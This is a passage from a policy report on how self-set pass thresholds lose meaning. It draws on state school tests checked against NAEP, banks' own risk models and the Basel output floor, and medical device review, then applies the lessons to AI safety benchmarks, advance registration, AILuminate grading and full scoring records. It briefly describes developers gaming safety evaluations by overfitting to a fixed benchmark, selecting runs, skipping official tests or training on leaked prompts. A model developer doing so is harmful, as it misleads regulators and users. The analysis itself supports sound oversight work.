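If states lowered their cutoffs to escape sanctions, standards should have fallen as the 2014 deadline approached, and at first they mostly did. Education Week (2009) reports that between 2005 and 2007 standards became less rigorous in at least 26 cases and more rigorous in 12, counting each subject and grade in each state as one case. According to eSchool News' *Federal researchers find lower standards in schools* (2009), 15 states lowered at least one standard, and Maine, Oklahoma and Wyoming did so in both subjects at both grades. Mark Schneider, who ran the federal statistics centre until 2008,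 told Education Week that many states were "changing the bar so that a lot more students will become proficient".

The next two years don't fit that explanation. NCES found that in 34 cases where states substantially changed their tests between 2007 and 2009, standards rose in 21 and fell in 5. Mississippi's cutoff for fourth-grade reading rose from the equivalent of 163 to 210. Over the longer period from 2005 to 2009, standards fell in 40 of 79 such cases and rose in 25. So the freedom to set their own standards led states to lower them more often than raise them, but not to a steady decline.

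States later raised their cutoffs much further. In 2013, 26 of 48 states set their fourth-grade reading cutoff below NAEP's "Basic" level. By 2019 only one did, and in 2022 two did. Congress replaced the law in 2015 and dropped its requirement that every pupil be proficient, so states had less to gain from a low cutoff. But many states had also adopted shared curriculum standards, and about ten of them used a common test. The mapping can't separate the effect of weaker incentives from the effect of more cooperation.

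A cutoff can also become easier without anyone changing it. NCES checked about 40 states whose tests stayed the same from 2007 to 2009. Depending on the subject and grade, 22 to 26 of them reported a change in pass rates that differed significantly from the change on NAEP, and in 17 to 22 the state's own figures were more favourable. McGrath (2026), in *Comparing States' Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading*, found a similar downward drift in the cutoffs' NAEP equivalents between 2022 and 2024. He attributes it to schools getting used to the test that matters most to them, so that pupils improve on it faster than on a more general test.

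Something similar happens when developers repeatedly improve a model against the same safety benchmark. The published cutoff stays at 95 per cent, but passing gradually becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe. An auditor who only checked whether the developers had changed the cutoff would miss this.

### Changes since 2024

KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025) describes how the state's education department worked with committees of teachers to set lower test cutoffs, which an oversight commission approved in July 2024. The department published that year's results without mentioning the change, so districts and families believed that pupils had made great progress. After journalists discovered the change, the commission restored the old cutoffs.

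In 2025 the share of third-graders whom the state rated proficient or better fell from 51 to 27 per cent in reading, but only from 38 to 33 per cent in maths. Changing a cutoff has a larger effect when more pupils score close to it, so the new cutoffs alone were not enough to predict the distortion. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* adds that, according to state records, the 2024 results under the old cutoffs would have been about the same as in 2023 or slightly lower.

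The department had followed a respectable procedure, with expert committees and formal approval, so an audit of the process alone could have found no problems. NAEP gave outsiders something to check besides the process. The Oklahoma Office of Educational Quality and Accountability's *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025) lists alignment with national benchmarks such as NAEP among the reasons for restoring the cutoffs.

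Illinois lowered its cutoffs openly, but readers still had trouble comparing the results with those of earlier years. The state approved the new cutoffs in August 2025 and applied them to tests pupils had taken that spring. Chalkbeat's *More Illinois students are proficient, new test scores show* (2025) reports that the share of proficient pupils rose from 39.4 to 52 per cent in English and from 27.9 to 38 per cent in maths. The state superintendent said the rates would have risen anyway, but the state didn't publish results under both the old and new cutoffs. Chicago's school district handled this better by recalculating its results for previous years with the new cutoffs.

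The change has a decent justification. Officials argued that the old cutoffs were among the highest in the country, and Yee and Cramer's mapping supports this. In 2022, Illinois's cutoffs were at NAEP's "Proficient" level in both subjects and both grades, which was true of few states. Illinois also raised its cutoff in science, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois lowers state test proficiency cut scores in math, English language arts* (2025), which a state that only wanted better headlines would be unlikely to have done.

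Kansas went further and checked its cutoffs against what happened to pupils later. *Kansas State Board of Education approves new state assessment cut scores* (2025), from the state's education department (KSDE), reports that only about one in four high-school pupils reached the top two levels, though more than half went on to succeed in college or a career. This is useful evidence that the old cutoffs were too strict as predictors of later success. But the result depends on how Kansas defines success, and a pupil can do well in a job without having mastered the maths on the test.

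In 2024 Virginia rated 72 per cent of its eighth-graders proficient in reading, more than double the share on NAEP, according to FutureEd. The Virginia Department of Education's *Raising Expectations in Virginia K-12 Education* (2025) says the state's new cutoffs are statistically equivalent to NAEP's "Proficient" and will be phased in over several years. Raising a cutoff is unpopular even when there is a good benchmark for it. In June 2026 the state's board considered a delay, according to WTOP News' *After criticism, Va. proposes two-year delay in raising school standards* (2026). In August, Mangrum's *Virginia schools show 'modest' improvements on SOLs* (2026) reported that the minimum scores had risen and fewer school districts had reached the statewide pass rates.

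Pennsylvania's case shows what a reviewer with the power to refuse can do. Redelmeier (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania state officials want to change cut scores* that in early November 2026 the education department proposed cutoffs that would rate more pupils "advanced", and wanted to apply them to tests from the previous spring. Officials argued that the existing cutoffs were more than a decade old, which is a fair reason to review them.

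The state's board rejected the proposal two weeks later by nine votes to five. *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores* (Redelmeier, 2026) quotes members who objected to the rushed consultation and to the choice of year, since many districts had had technical trouble with online tests that spring. The board could refuse because the department hadn't made a good enough case, without having to prove that the department was gaming the results. The refusal meant that families had to wait longer for their results.

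Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) points out that such revisions are routine. New York and Wisconsin also lowered their cutoffs and then reported higher pass rates in 2024. But New York's proficiency rates fell on half of the NAEP tests, and most of Wisconsin's NAEP scores declined. Anyone who saw only the state figures would have concluded that schools in both states were recovering.

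In NCES's preliminary mapping for 2024, only Massachusetts and Rhode Island still have fourth-grade reading standards at NAEP's "Proficient" level, down from six states in 2022. Oklahoma and Alaska lowered their cutoffs in between, but Illinois also dropped out of the group a year before it changed anything. Illinois's drop may be drift, or it may come from the rougher method behind the preliminary figures.

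### Banks that estimate their own risks

Banks fund their loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly their shareholders' money. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the major economies, sets the international minimum, which is

capital ≥ 8% × (loan 1 × risk weight 1 + loan 2 × risk weight 2 + …).

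The sum in brackets is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the standard rules, a loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a risk weight of 100 per cent. Since the Basel II reforms of 2004, large banks have been able to base the weights on their own estimates instead, if their supervisor approves the model. The bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if that happened. The Committee's formula turns these estimates into a weight.

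For example, a bank might lend a company €100 million for two and a half years, with 45 per cent of the money lost if the company defaults. If the bank puts the chance of default at 1 per cent, the formula gives a weight of 92 per cent, and the bank needs about €7.4 million of capital. At 0.5 per cent, the weight is 70 per cent and the bank needs €5.6 million. The more optimistic estimate frees €1.8 million for more lending.

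School tests and their cutoffs differed between states. Banks share a cutoff of 8 per cent and a formula, but they supply the most important inputs themselves. The equivalent in AI would be a regulator that fixes the pass threshold but lets each company choose the judge that scores its system.

For *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee tested how much the inputs differ by having 32 major international banks report their estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies. It also used supervisors' data on more than 100 banks and found considerable variation in their average risk weights. Up to three quarters of that variation came from real differences in what the banks owned, and the rest came from differences in how banks and supervisors applied the rules.

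The banks mostly agreed on how to rank the borrowers they had in common by risk, but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's safety scorers had a similar pattern, at least for the safest and least safe models. The Committee calculated that if the banks had held identical loans, these disagreements would have moved the outliers' reported capital ratios up to about 2 percentage points above or below a 10 per cent benchmark, while 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within 1 point.

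For most banks, then, the numbers were roughly comparable. The Committee suspected that much of the disagreement came from a lack of data. Governments and large banks rarely default, so banks have to rely on judgment, and honest experts can judge differently.

### Honest differences and shaded estimates

The Committee's exercise couldn't show whether any bank had reported less risk than it believed it faced in order to hold less capital. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, looked for evidence in syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Because the banks in a syndicate lend to the same company, their estimates of its risk should not depend on how much capital each bank has.

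Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. The link was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder for a supervisor to challenge. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests the estimates contained less real information.

Incompetence could explain part of the pattern, since a badly run bank might be both short of capital and poor at modelling. But incompetence alone would produce errors in both directions, and those errors wouldn't obviously grow with the amount of capital a bank could save.

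*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) also uses data on which borrowers later defaulted. German banks began to use their own models for capital requirements in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the standard rules.

The banks' default estimates for loans under the models were systematically too low. An earlier version of the study put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which is large when a typical estimate is around 1 or 2 per cent. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than those under the standard rules, but more of them defaulted. The underreporting was worse at banks that stood to gain more from it.

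Both kinds of loans went through the financial crisis, so the crisis does not explain the difference between them, even if it made honest forecasts from 2007 look too optimistic. The interest rates are stronger evidence. Banks charged more for the loans that their models rated as safe, so someone at the banks evidently knew that these borrowers were risky.

These studies suggest a few ways to tell honest disagreement from shading.

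| Evidence | If the differences are honest | If banks shade their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Several banks rate one borrower | Estimates vary for reasons unrelated to capital | Banks short of capital give lower estimates |
| Later defaults | Errors go both ways over a whole business cycle | Defaults exceed the estimates, mostly where capital savings are largest |
| Interest rates | Rates match the reported risk | Rates are too high for the reported risk |

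All three require data on many loans. A supervisor with data on only one loan from one bank would be about as helpless as someone trying to decide whether one chatbot maker chose a 90 per cent cutoff in good faith.

### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to limit how much banks could save by using their own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (RWA) can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules would give:

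RWA = the larger of (RWA from the bank's models) and (72.5% × RWA from the standard rules).

The European Union started with a floor of 50 per cent in 2025 and will reach the full 72.5 per cent in 2030. Here is the effect of the full floor on three invented banks, each with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard rules.

| Bank | RWA from its own models | RWA with the floor | Minimum capital without the floor | Minimum capital with the floor |
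|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40 billion | €72.5 billion | €3.2 billion | €5.8 billion |
| B | €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €4.8 billion | €5.8 billion |
| C | €80 billion | €80 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |

The floor applies whatever the reason for a low estimate. Supervisors don't have to prove that Bank A deliberately underestimated its risk, because its capital requirement can't fall more than 27.5 per cent below the standard one.

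The objection is that Bank A's loans may really be that safe. It now needs as much capital as Bank B, so it gets no reward for its more careful lending. It could sell some of its safest loans and buy riskier ones until its models show €72.5 billion, without needing any more capital. Banks with large portfolios of safe mortgages have complained about this for years. Their complaint is reasonable, because the standard rules put loans into broad classes and a floor based on those rules is just as crude.

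The strength of the objection depends on how accurate the banks' estimates are. If Bank A's figure of €40 billion is accurate, the floor makes a useful measure less sensitive to risk, but if the true figure is €65 billion, the measure was much less sensitive to begin with. The German evidence suggests that at least some of the low figures were too low, so a floor is a reasonable compromise, though neither study shows that 72.5% is better than 65% or 80%.

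The Committee still let banks use their own models above the floor, but it restricted them for loans to large companies and other banks, where there is little data to check loss estimates against. For those loans, banks can still estimate the chance of default but must now use a standard figure for the loss.

### Medical devices and their reviewers

Medical devices offer the strongest argument for letting companies set their own limits. Their risk standard, ISO 14971, covers everything from thermometers to heart pumps, so no single level of acceptable risk could suit them all. A stroke risk of 1 in 20 might be acceptable for a heart pump whose patients would otherwise die within months, but it would be unacceptable for a thermometer. The draft AI standard prEN 18228 closely follows ISO 14971's scope sentence.

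The standard requires the company to write a policy for acceptable risk and to set criteria for each device in a risk plan. The policy has to take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and others. The company then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and adds safeguards. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and the company has no practical way to reduce it, the company has to show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. After launch, it has to collect reports from users and revise the analysis if the device proves more dangerous than expected.

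For higher-risk devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or a notified body in the European Union also has to agree. The company's criteria are then more like a proposal, because the reviewer can withhold approval if it finds the remaining risk too high.

EU law limits the company's freedom further. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A company might set a limit of one dangerous overdose per 10,000 uses of an infusion pump and meet it. If a cheap valve would cut the rate to one in 100,000 without any drawback for patients, the company still has to fit it.

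For some devices, more specific standards also set numerical limits. ISO 15197 requires at least 95 per cent of a home blood glucose meter's readings to be close to the laboratory value, which means within 15 per cent at normal and high glucose levels. A sector profile could set similar limits for an AI product.

Klonoff and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors*, bought meters on the American market and tested them against a similar limit. Only 6 of the 18 passed all three rounds of testing. Some of the others had reached the market under older, looser limits, so the results don't show that the twelve makers cheated or that their reviewers were careless. But people with diabetes could not assume that an approved meter met the current limit.

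The best way to test whether reviewers are consistent would be to send the same risk file to many notified bodies and compare their verdicts, much as the Basel Committee compared banks' assessments of the same borrowers. An undercover investigation described in Cohen (2012), *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation*, came fairly close. Journalists invented a company with an artificial hip whose design resembled one already recalled for safety reasons, and they found a notified body willing to certify it. We can't tell from one case how common lax reviewers were, but companies could choose which notified body to hire, so a few lax ones would have been enough for unsafe devices to be certified.

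Hwang and colleagues (2016) compared outcomes in *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States*. Of the devices that reached the European market first, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those that reached the American market first. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the devices, the rate was about three times as high for those that reached the European market first.

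Makers used the same general approach to risk in the US and Europe, so differences in regulatory review may explain some of this gap. The FDA typically demanded stronger clinical evidence for the riskiest devices. But companies chose where to launch first and may have taken their less proven products to Europe. The study covers the period before the EU tightened its rules in 2017, so the gap may be smaller now.

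A reviewer can also miss a danger by looking mainly at procedures. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use, while a German notified body regularly inspected its quality system. PIP committed fraud, which no choice of cutoff would have prevented. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence of a problem. The current rules require surprise inspections.

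Review makes the limits a company sets for itself much more defensible, but only if the reviewer can examine the product and the company can't switch to a more lenient reviewer. AI developers under the Illinois law will choose their own auditors, whose job looks narrower than a medical device reviewer's.

### What AI has in place of NAEP and loan defaults

AI safety has no equivalent of NAEP, a test that everyone has to take under the same conditions. MLCommons grades chatbots against a common reference, and government institutes have tested a few models together, but neither exercise covers every developer.

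In one respect, researchers have an easier job with AI than with schools, because they can send the same prompts to any publicly available model and score the replies themselves, without waiting for Congress to require it. They can't do this with models that companies use only internally, and they usually don't have the replies behind a company's published result.

The mapping method could partly carry over. Suppose a company's scorer rates 95 per cent of a chatbot's replies as safe. A tester could run the same replies through a common scorer that grades severity from 0 to 100, then find the grade that 95 per cent of them fall below. If that grade is 20 for one company and 60 for another, the second company's threshold for "safe" is much more lenient. As with the state tests, the result would be useful only if each company's scorer and the common scorer ranked the replies in roughly the same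 order of severity.

An equivalent of loan defaults is harder to find for everyday AI products. Bank regulators define a default in fairly specific terms, such as a payment more than 90 days late, and banks have to keep the records. Similar records could exist for AI products. A nursing home usually finds out when its fall detector has missed a fall, and if it reported these misses, a regulator could compare them with the miss rate the maker claimed. But somebody would have to collect the reports and define what counts as a miss. Harm from a chatbot is harder to trace, because a customer who gets sick after following bad advice may never connect the illness to the advice.

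An auditor could also compare what a company tells regulators with how it behaves when its own money is at stake, as the interest rates in the German study make possible for banks. If a developer reports that an AI agent is very unlikely to damage a customer's files but doesn't let the agent work unsupervised on the developer's own files, the auditor should ask why. The developer may have a good reason, such as unusually valuable files, so the difference would only justify a closer look.

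There are hardly any outcomes to compare with a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk. Bank regulators had a milder version of this problem with loans to large companies and other banks, and they responded by restricting banks' use of their own numbers. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice let developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risks. Bank regulators could fall back on standard figures, but nobody has agreed on such figures for the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

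## Evidence on repairs: advance commitment, shared reference systems and full scoring records

A regulator can make the cutoffs companies set for themselves more informative without first deciding what level of risk is safe. It can require a company to choose its test and cutoff before seeing the results, to report results relative to a shared reference system, or to keep records that let outsiders rescore the same answers. Each requirement leaves the company some freedom, and there is some evidence from medicine and AI testing on how well they work.

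### What happened when heart trials had to register

A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, a useless drug has many chances to look good. At the usual significance level, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of seeming beneficial on any one outcome. With twenty independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent.

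Registration limits this choice. Researchers enter their primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the drug, in a public registry. Readers can then compare the entry with the published paper.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 per cent) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

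The best evidence that registration mattered is that researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one in 12 of the 25 later trials. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have presented almost half of the trials as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which makes a benefit harder to show, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after). Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have made the results more favourable. Unpublished failures can't explain much either. Even if all ten unpublished trials that the search found were failures from before 2000, 17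 of the 40 earlier trials would still have been successes.

The outcomes measured also changed. About half of the earlier trials measured a stand-in for health, such as blood pressure or artery width. Drugs can improve these more easily than they can prevent deaths. But the drop remains when those trials are excluded. By a rough count from the study's list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

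Two other explanations for the drop are harder to dismiss. Routine heart care kept improving, so new treatments had less to add. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because registration began for every trial at the same time, the data can't separate its effect from other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it caused the drop. Registering a trial before publication is also a weaker safeguard than registering it before the first patient enrols. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so some researchers may have registered an outcome when data were already coming in.

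*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 very large trials, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33, or 27.5 per cent. The old rate of 57 per cent looks unusually high by comparison, although the two sets of trials differ. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but 55 trials can't show how much.

### Advance commitment for AI tests

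For an AI company, the equivalent is a dated public entry that fixes the prompts, scorer, number of attempts and cutoff. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for two parts of this, setting the number of attempts beforehand and tying results to a fixed model version. With such an entry, anyone could see if a company planned a cutoff of 95 per cent, scored 93 and then lowered the cutoff to 90.

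But a lax cutoff set early is still lax, and the same goes for the risk tiers that companies set in advance under the EU's code of practice.

A company may also know roughly what it will score before it commits. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test for the AILuminate benchmark that uses the official scorer and a random selection of about half the full prompt set. Companies may use the result internally but may not publish it under the MLCommons name. The practice test helps engineers find problems before the official test, but it also lets a company with a bad practice result skip the official test, so the public would see mostly good results. A registry would have to include practice runs to prevent this.

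### How AILuminate turns unsafe rates into grades

A shared reference system can help a buyer compare a company that chose a cutoff of 2 per cent with one that chose 10 per cent, because testers put every chatbot on the same scale. Advance commitment doesn't help with that comparison.

The current AILuminate safety test, version 1.0, covers twelve kinds of harm, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. According to MLCommons, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of specially tuned models judges the replies. MLCommons then calculates

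relative score = chatbot's unsafe rate / reference system's unsafe rate.

The reference rate is the worse of the scores from the two small open-weight models behind the reference system. The table shows the grades under two invented reference rates.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe rate if the reference is at 2% | Unsafe rate if the reference is at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
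| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3–6% | 1.5–3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | above 6% | above 3% |

Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit. A chatbot with an unsafe rate of 1.8 per cent is "Good" when the reference is at 2 per cent. If better small models lower the reference to 1 per cent, the same chatbot becomes "Fair" even if its answers are no worse. The advantage is that the standard rises as the technology improves, without a committee having to agree on a new number. As long as older models stay eligible, the reference should rarely get worse on the same test, but new prompts or a new judge could move it in either direction.

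A reader who knows both reference rates can convert an old result:

new relative score = old relative score × (old reference rate / new reference rate).

In the example, 0.9 × (2 / 1) = 1.8. This calculation requires the exact score and works only if the prompts and the scorer stayed the same. If the reference rate halves, a chatbot known only to have been "Good" could now be anywhere from 1 to 3 times the reference, which covers both "Good" and "Fair". So MLCommons sensibly requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the language, the full benchmark name, the version, the tested system and the date they looked up the result.

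The fixed and relative limits can also overlap. If the reference rate were 0.2 per cent, no chatbot could be rated "Very Good", because any chatbot with less than half that rate would already be "Excellent".

Comparing a chatbot with a reference system reduces the effect of judge errors, since the judge makes errors on the reference too, but does not eliminate it. Suppose a chatbot's true unsafe rate is 0.5 per cent and the reference's is 2 per cent. The ratio is 0.25, so the chatbot should get a "Very Good". A judge that catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones would measure rates of about 1.5 and 3 per cent. That makes the ratio just over 0.5, so the chatbot gets only a "Good". With this judge no chatbot could be "Excellent", because even a perfect one would have a measured unsafe rate of 1 per cent.

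### What a shared reference leaves open

A "Good" chatbot is about as safe as the best small open models on these prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which gives demonstration results for Chinese, warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is "risk free". If the reference models often tell people to mix bleach with descaler, a chatbot that does so equally often is still "Good". To judge whether the risk is acceptable, a buyer needs to see the rate of unsafe responses itself.

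The test also covers only single prompts and replies, so it leaves out harm that develops over a long conversation. A company could make its chatbot look safer by advertising the AILuminate grade and saying nothing about how the chatbot handles long conversations.

Companies can also stay out, whereas Congress made the states take part in NAEP. In the Chinese demonstration, MLCommons graded 15 anonymous systems, rating three "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". Three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, met the requirements for inclusion but have no grade, because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The providers may have had harmless reasons, but a buyer can't tell whether they did.

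### Records that let outsiders score a test again

A useful scoring record needs to include the judge's instructions and rating scale as well as its name. Three of the five scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but rated the same answers quite differently because their instructions and scales differed.

A reader who wants to rescore or convert a result needs the following.

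| Part of the record | What it contains | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version, filters, built-in instructions, tools and hosting service | Check that customers get the system the company tested |
| Prompts | Full text, source, language and method of selection | See which harms the test covers |
| Settings | Randomness, length limit and attempts per prompt | Repeat the test |
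| Replies | Every reply, including unreadable ones | Apply a different scorer |
| Scorer | Judge and version, instructions, rubric, scale, sample judgments and policy for disagreements | Apply the same scorer to another system |
| Single scores | The score of each attempt, before any averaging | Apply a different counting rule or cutoff |
| Judge errors | Results of a human check on a sample of this system's replies | Correct the measured unsafe rate |
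| Decision | Cutoff, reasons, dates of changes and number of test runs | Look for moved cutoffs and selected runs |

The replies and single scores matter most, since a reader can't reconstruct them from an average.

### How complete the existing records are

Batzner and colleagues built a shared format for test results that can record most of the technical fields. By May 2026 its repository held more than 200,000 results from 31 original formats, which makes it a useful check on what testers report. They calculated how often each field was filled in, giving every original format equal weight.

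| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Name of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature (how random the replies are) | 23% |
| Maximum length of a reply | 23% |

If every result counts equally, some fields are less complete. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98 per cent of results. Most of these results are not safety tests, and contributors copied many of them from public rankings. The original testers may therefore have more complete notes, but readers have only what they published.

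The format accepts incomplete records on purpose, because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. A conformance specification could use the same format and make the fields compulsory.

Detailed records can expose errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks on three models and compared the scores with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe. On another, the official file contained empty replies from one model, all scored zero, but the model gave real answers in the rerun. Even these records couldn't always explain a difference when details about how the model ran were missing.

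Official guidance encourages better records without requiring them. NIST's draft AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, is meant to make automated benchmark tests of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary, so a company can leave the temperature or the judge's instructions out of its records without breaking any rule. The international guidance from NAAIMES (2026) excludes tests of safeguards, even automated ones that check whether a model refuses harmful requests, although many safety claims about chatbots depend on such tests.

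A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, presents methods for measuring statistical uncertainty. It demonstrates them on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and finds that the methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Many researchers don't report uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

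### A proposal to match claims to disclosure

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) makes a stricter proposal. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would set conditions for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Authors would list each such claim and the evidence needed to check it. They would also state the model version, test environment and filters they used, and how uncertain their results are.

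How much they may claim would then depend on how much they disclose.

| Disclosure | Who can check the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with the prompts, code, rubrics and model version | The full claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background information only |

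Under the last rule, a company may keep its evidence secret but can't use that evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. The rule would also be good for conformance claims, because it gives companies a reason to disclose evidence without forcing them to publish anything dangerous.

Nobody has tested the proposal yet. It covers only papers at one conference, so a company can still publish its claim on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review. That is true of some research, but peer review probably matters less for a product announcement.

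The proposal also requires authors to explain their threshold but doesn't specify a value. In its invented example, a panel notices that the judge disagreed with most human reviewers on about 8 per cent of a 200-prompt sample, and that the authors ignored this when comparing the result with their threshold. The panel still finds the claim adequately supported. If the threshold were an unsafe rate of 2 per cent, errors on 8 per cent of replies could easily determine whether the result met it.

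### Secrecy, leaked tests and cost

Some records are too dangerous to publish, such as a model's detailed advice on growing a pathogen. Confidential review is a reasonable answer, but there are few qualified reviewers and many have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed terms, access logs and a ban on panellists reviewing anyone they have co-written a paper with in the past five years. These rules reduce the problem but shrink the pool of reviewers further. The case for secrecy is much weaker for ordinary products. For example, a hardware chain's chatbot records about descaler would not teach anyone a dangerous skill, and the chain can remove customers' names.

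Leaked prompts are a more general problem, because a developer can train its model on them. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and its scorer private for this reason. NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't rescore a secret test, so an independent body has to hold the full record. That body could publish the prompts and replies when it replaces the prompts, so that readers could check the results later.

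Storing the records costs very little, since a thousand replies of 300 words take up about two megabytes. Running the tests costs much more, and UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. The results are therefore worth keeping, because otherwise each sceptic has to pay for a new run. Batzner and colleagues estimate conservatively that repeating just the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

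UK AISI has released a tool that saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. A company that uses such a tool should record the stopping rule before testing begins, because otherwise it could stop after a run of lucky results.

Human review takes more time. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a confidential review to take 40 to 60 hours per paper, so a trial with five papers would take 200 to 300 hours. A large developer can staff that for a claim about biological weapons. A small company could instead have two people each check the same 200 replies, which takes about 13 hours in total at two minutes per reply.

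### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose the hardware chain announces that its chatbot "passed rigorous safety testing". In the test, the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 12 of 1,000 prompts, or 1.2 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent cutoff the chain had set beforehand.

But these prompts are only a sample of what customers might ask. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range for the underlying rate. Its upper end is

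[*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.012 and *n* = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. If the upper end must lie below the cutoff, the chatbot fails. With 11 unsafe answers it would have passed.

The stricter rule gives customers more protection but fails more good chatbots. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 2 per cent has about a 56 per cent chance of passing on the observed rate, and about a 2 per cent chance under the stricter rule. But a chatbot with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail the stricter rule about 30 per cent of the time. The chain can reduce these failures with a larger test. If it found 24 unsafe answers in 2,000, the observed rate would still be 1.2 per cent, but the upper end would fall to 1.8 per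 cent.

Even the choice of formula can change the verdict. The simplest textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), has an upper end of 1.9 per cent, so the chatbot would pass. Neither formula allows for judge errors. If the judge flags 60 per cent of unsafe answers and no safe ones, 12 flagged answers correspond to about 20 unsafe answers.

The chain could replace its announcement with this:

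> We tested version 2.4 of our chatbot, with the filters our customers get, on 1,000 questions about hazardous products, one attempt each. Our scorer rated 12 answers unsafe (1.2 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 0.7 to 2.1). Before testing this version, we published a cutoff of 2 per cent for the observed rate, and the chatbot met it. It would have failed a rule requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 2 per cent. This was our only run. The prompts, answers, scoring instructions, human checks and reasons for the cutoff are on our website.

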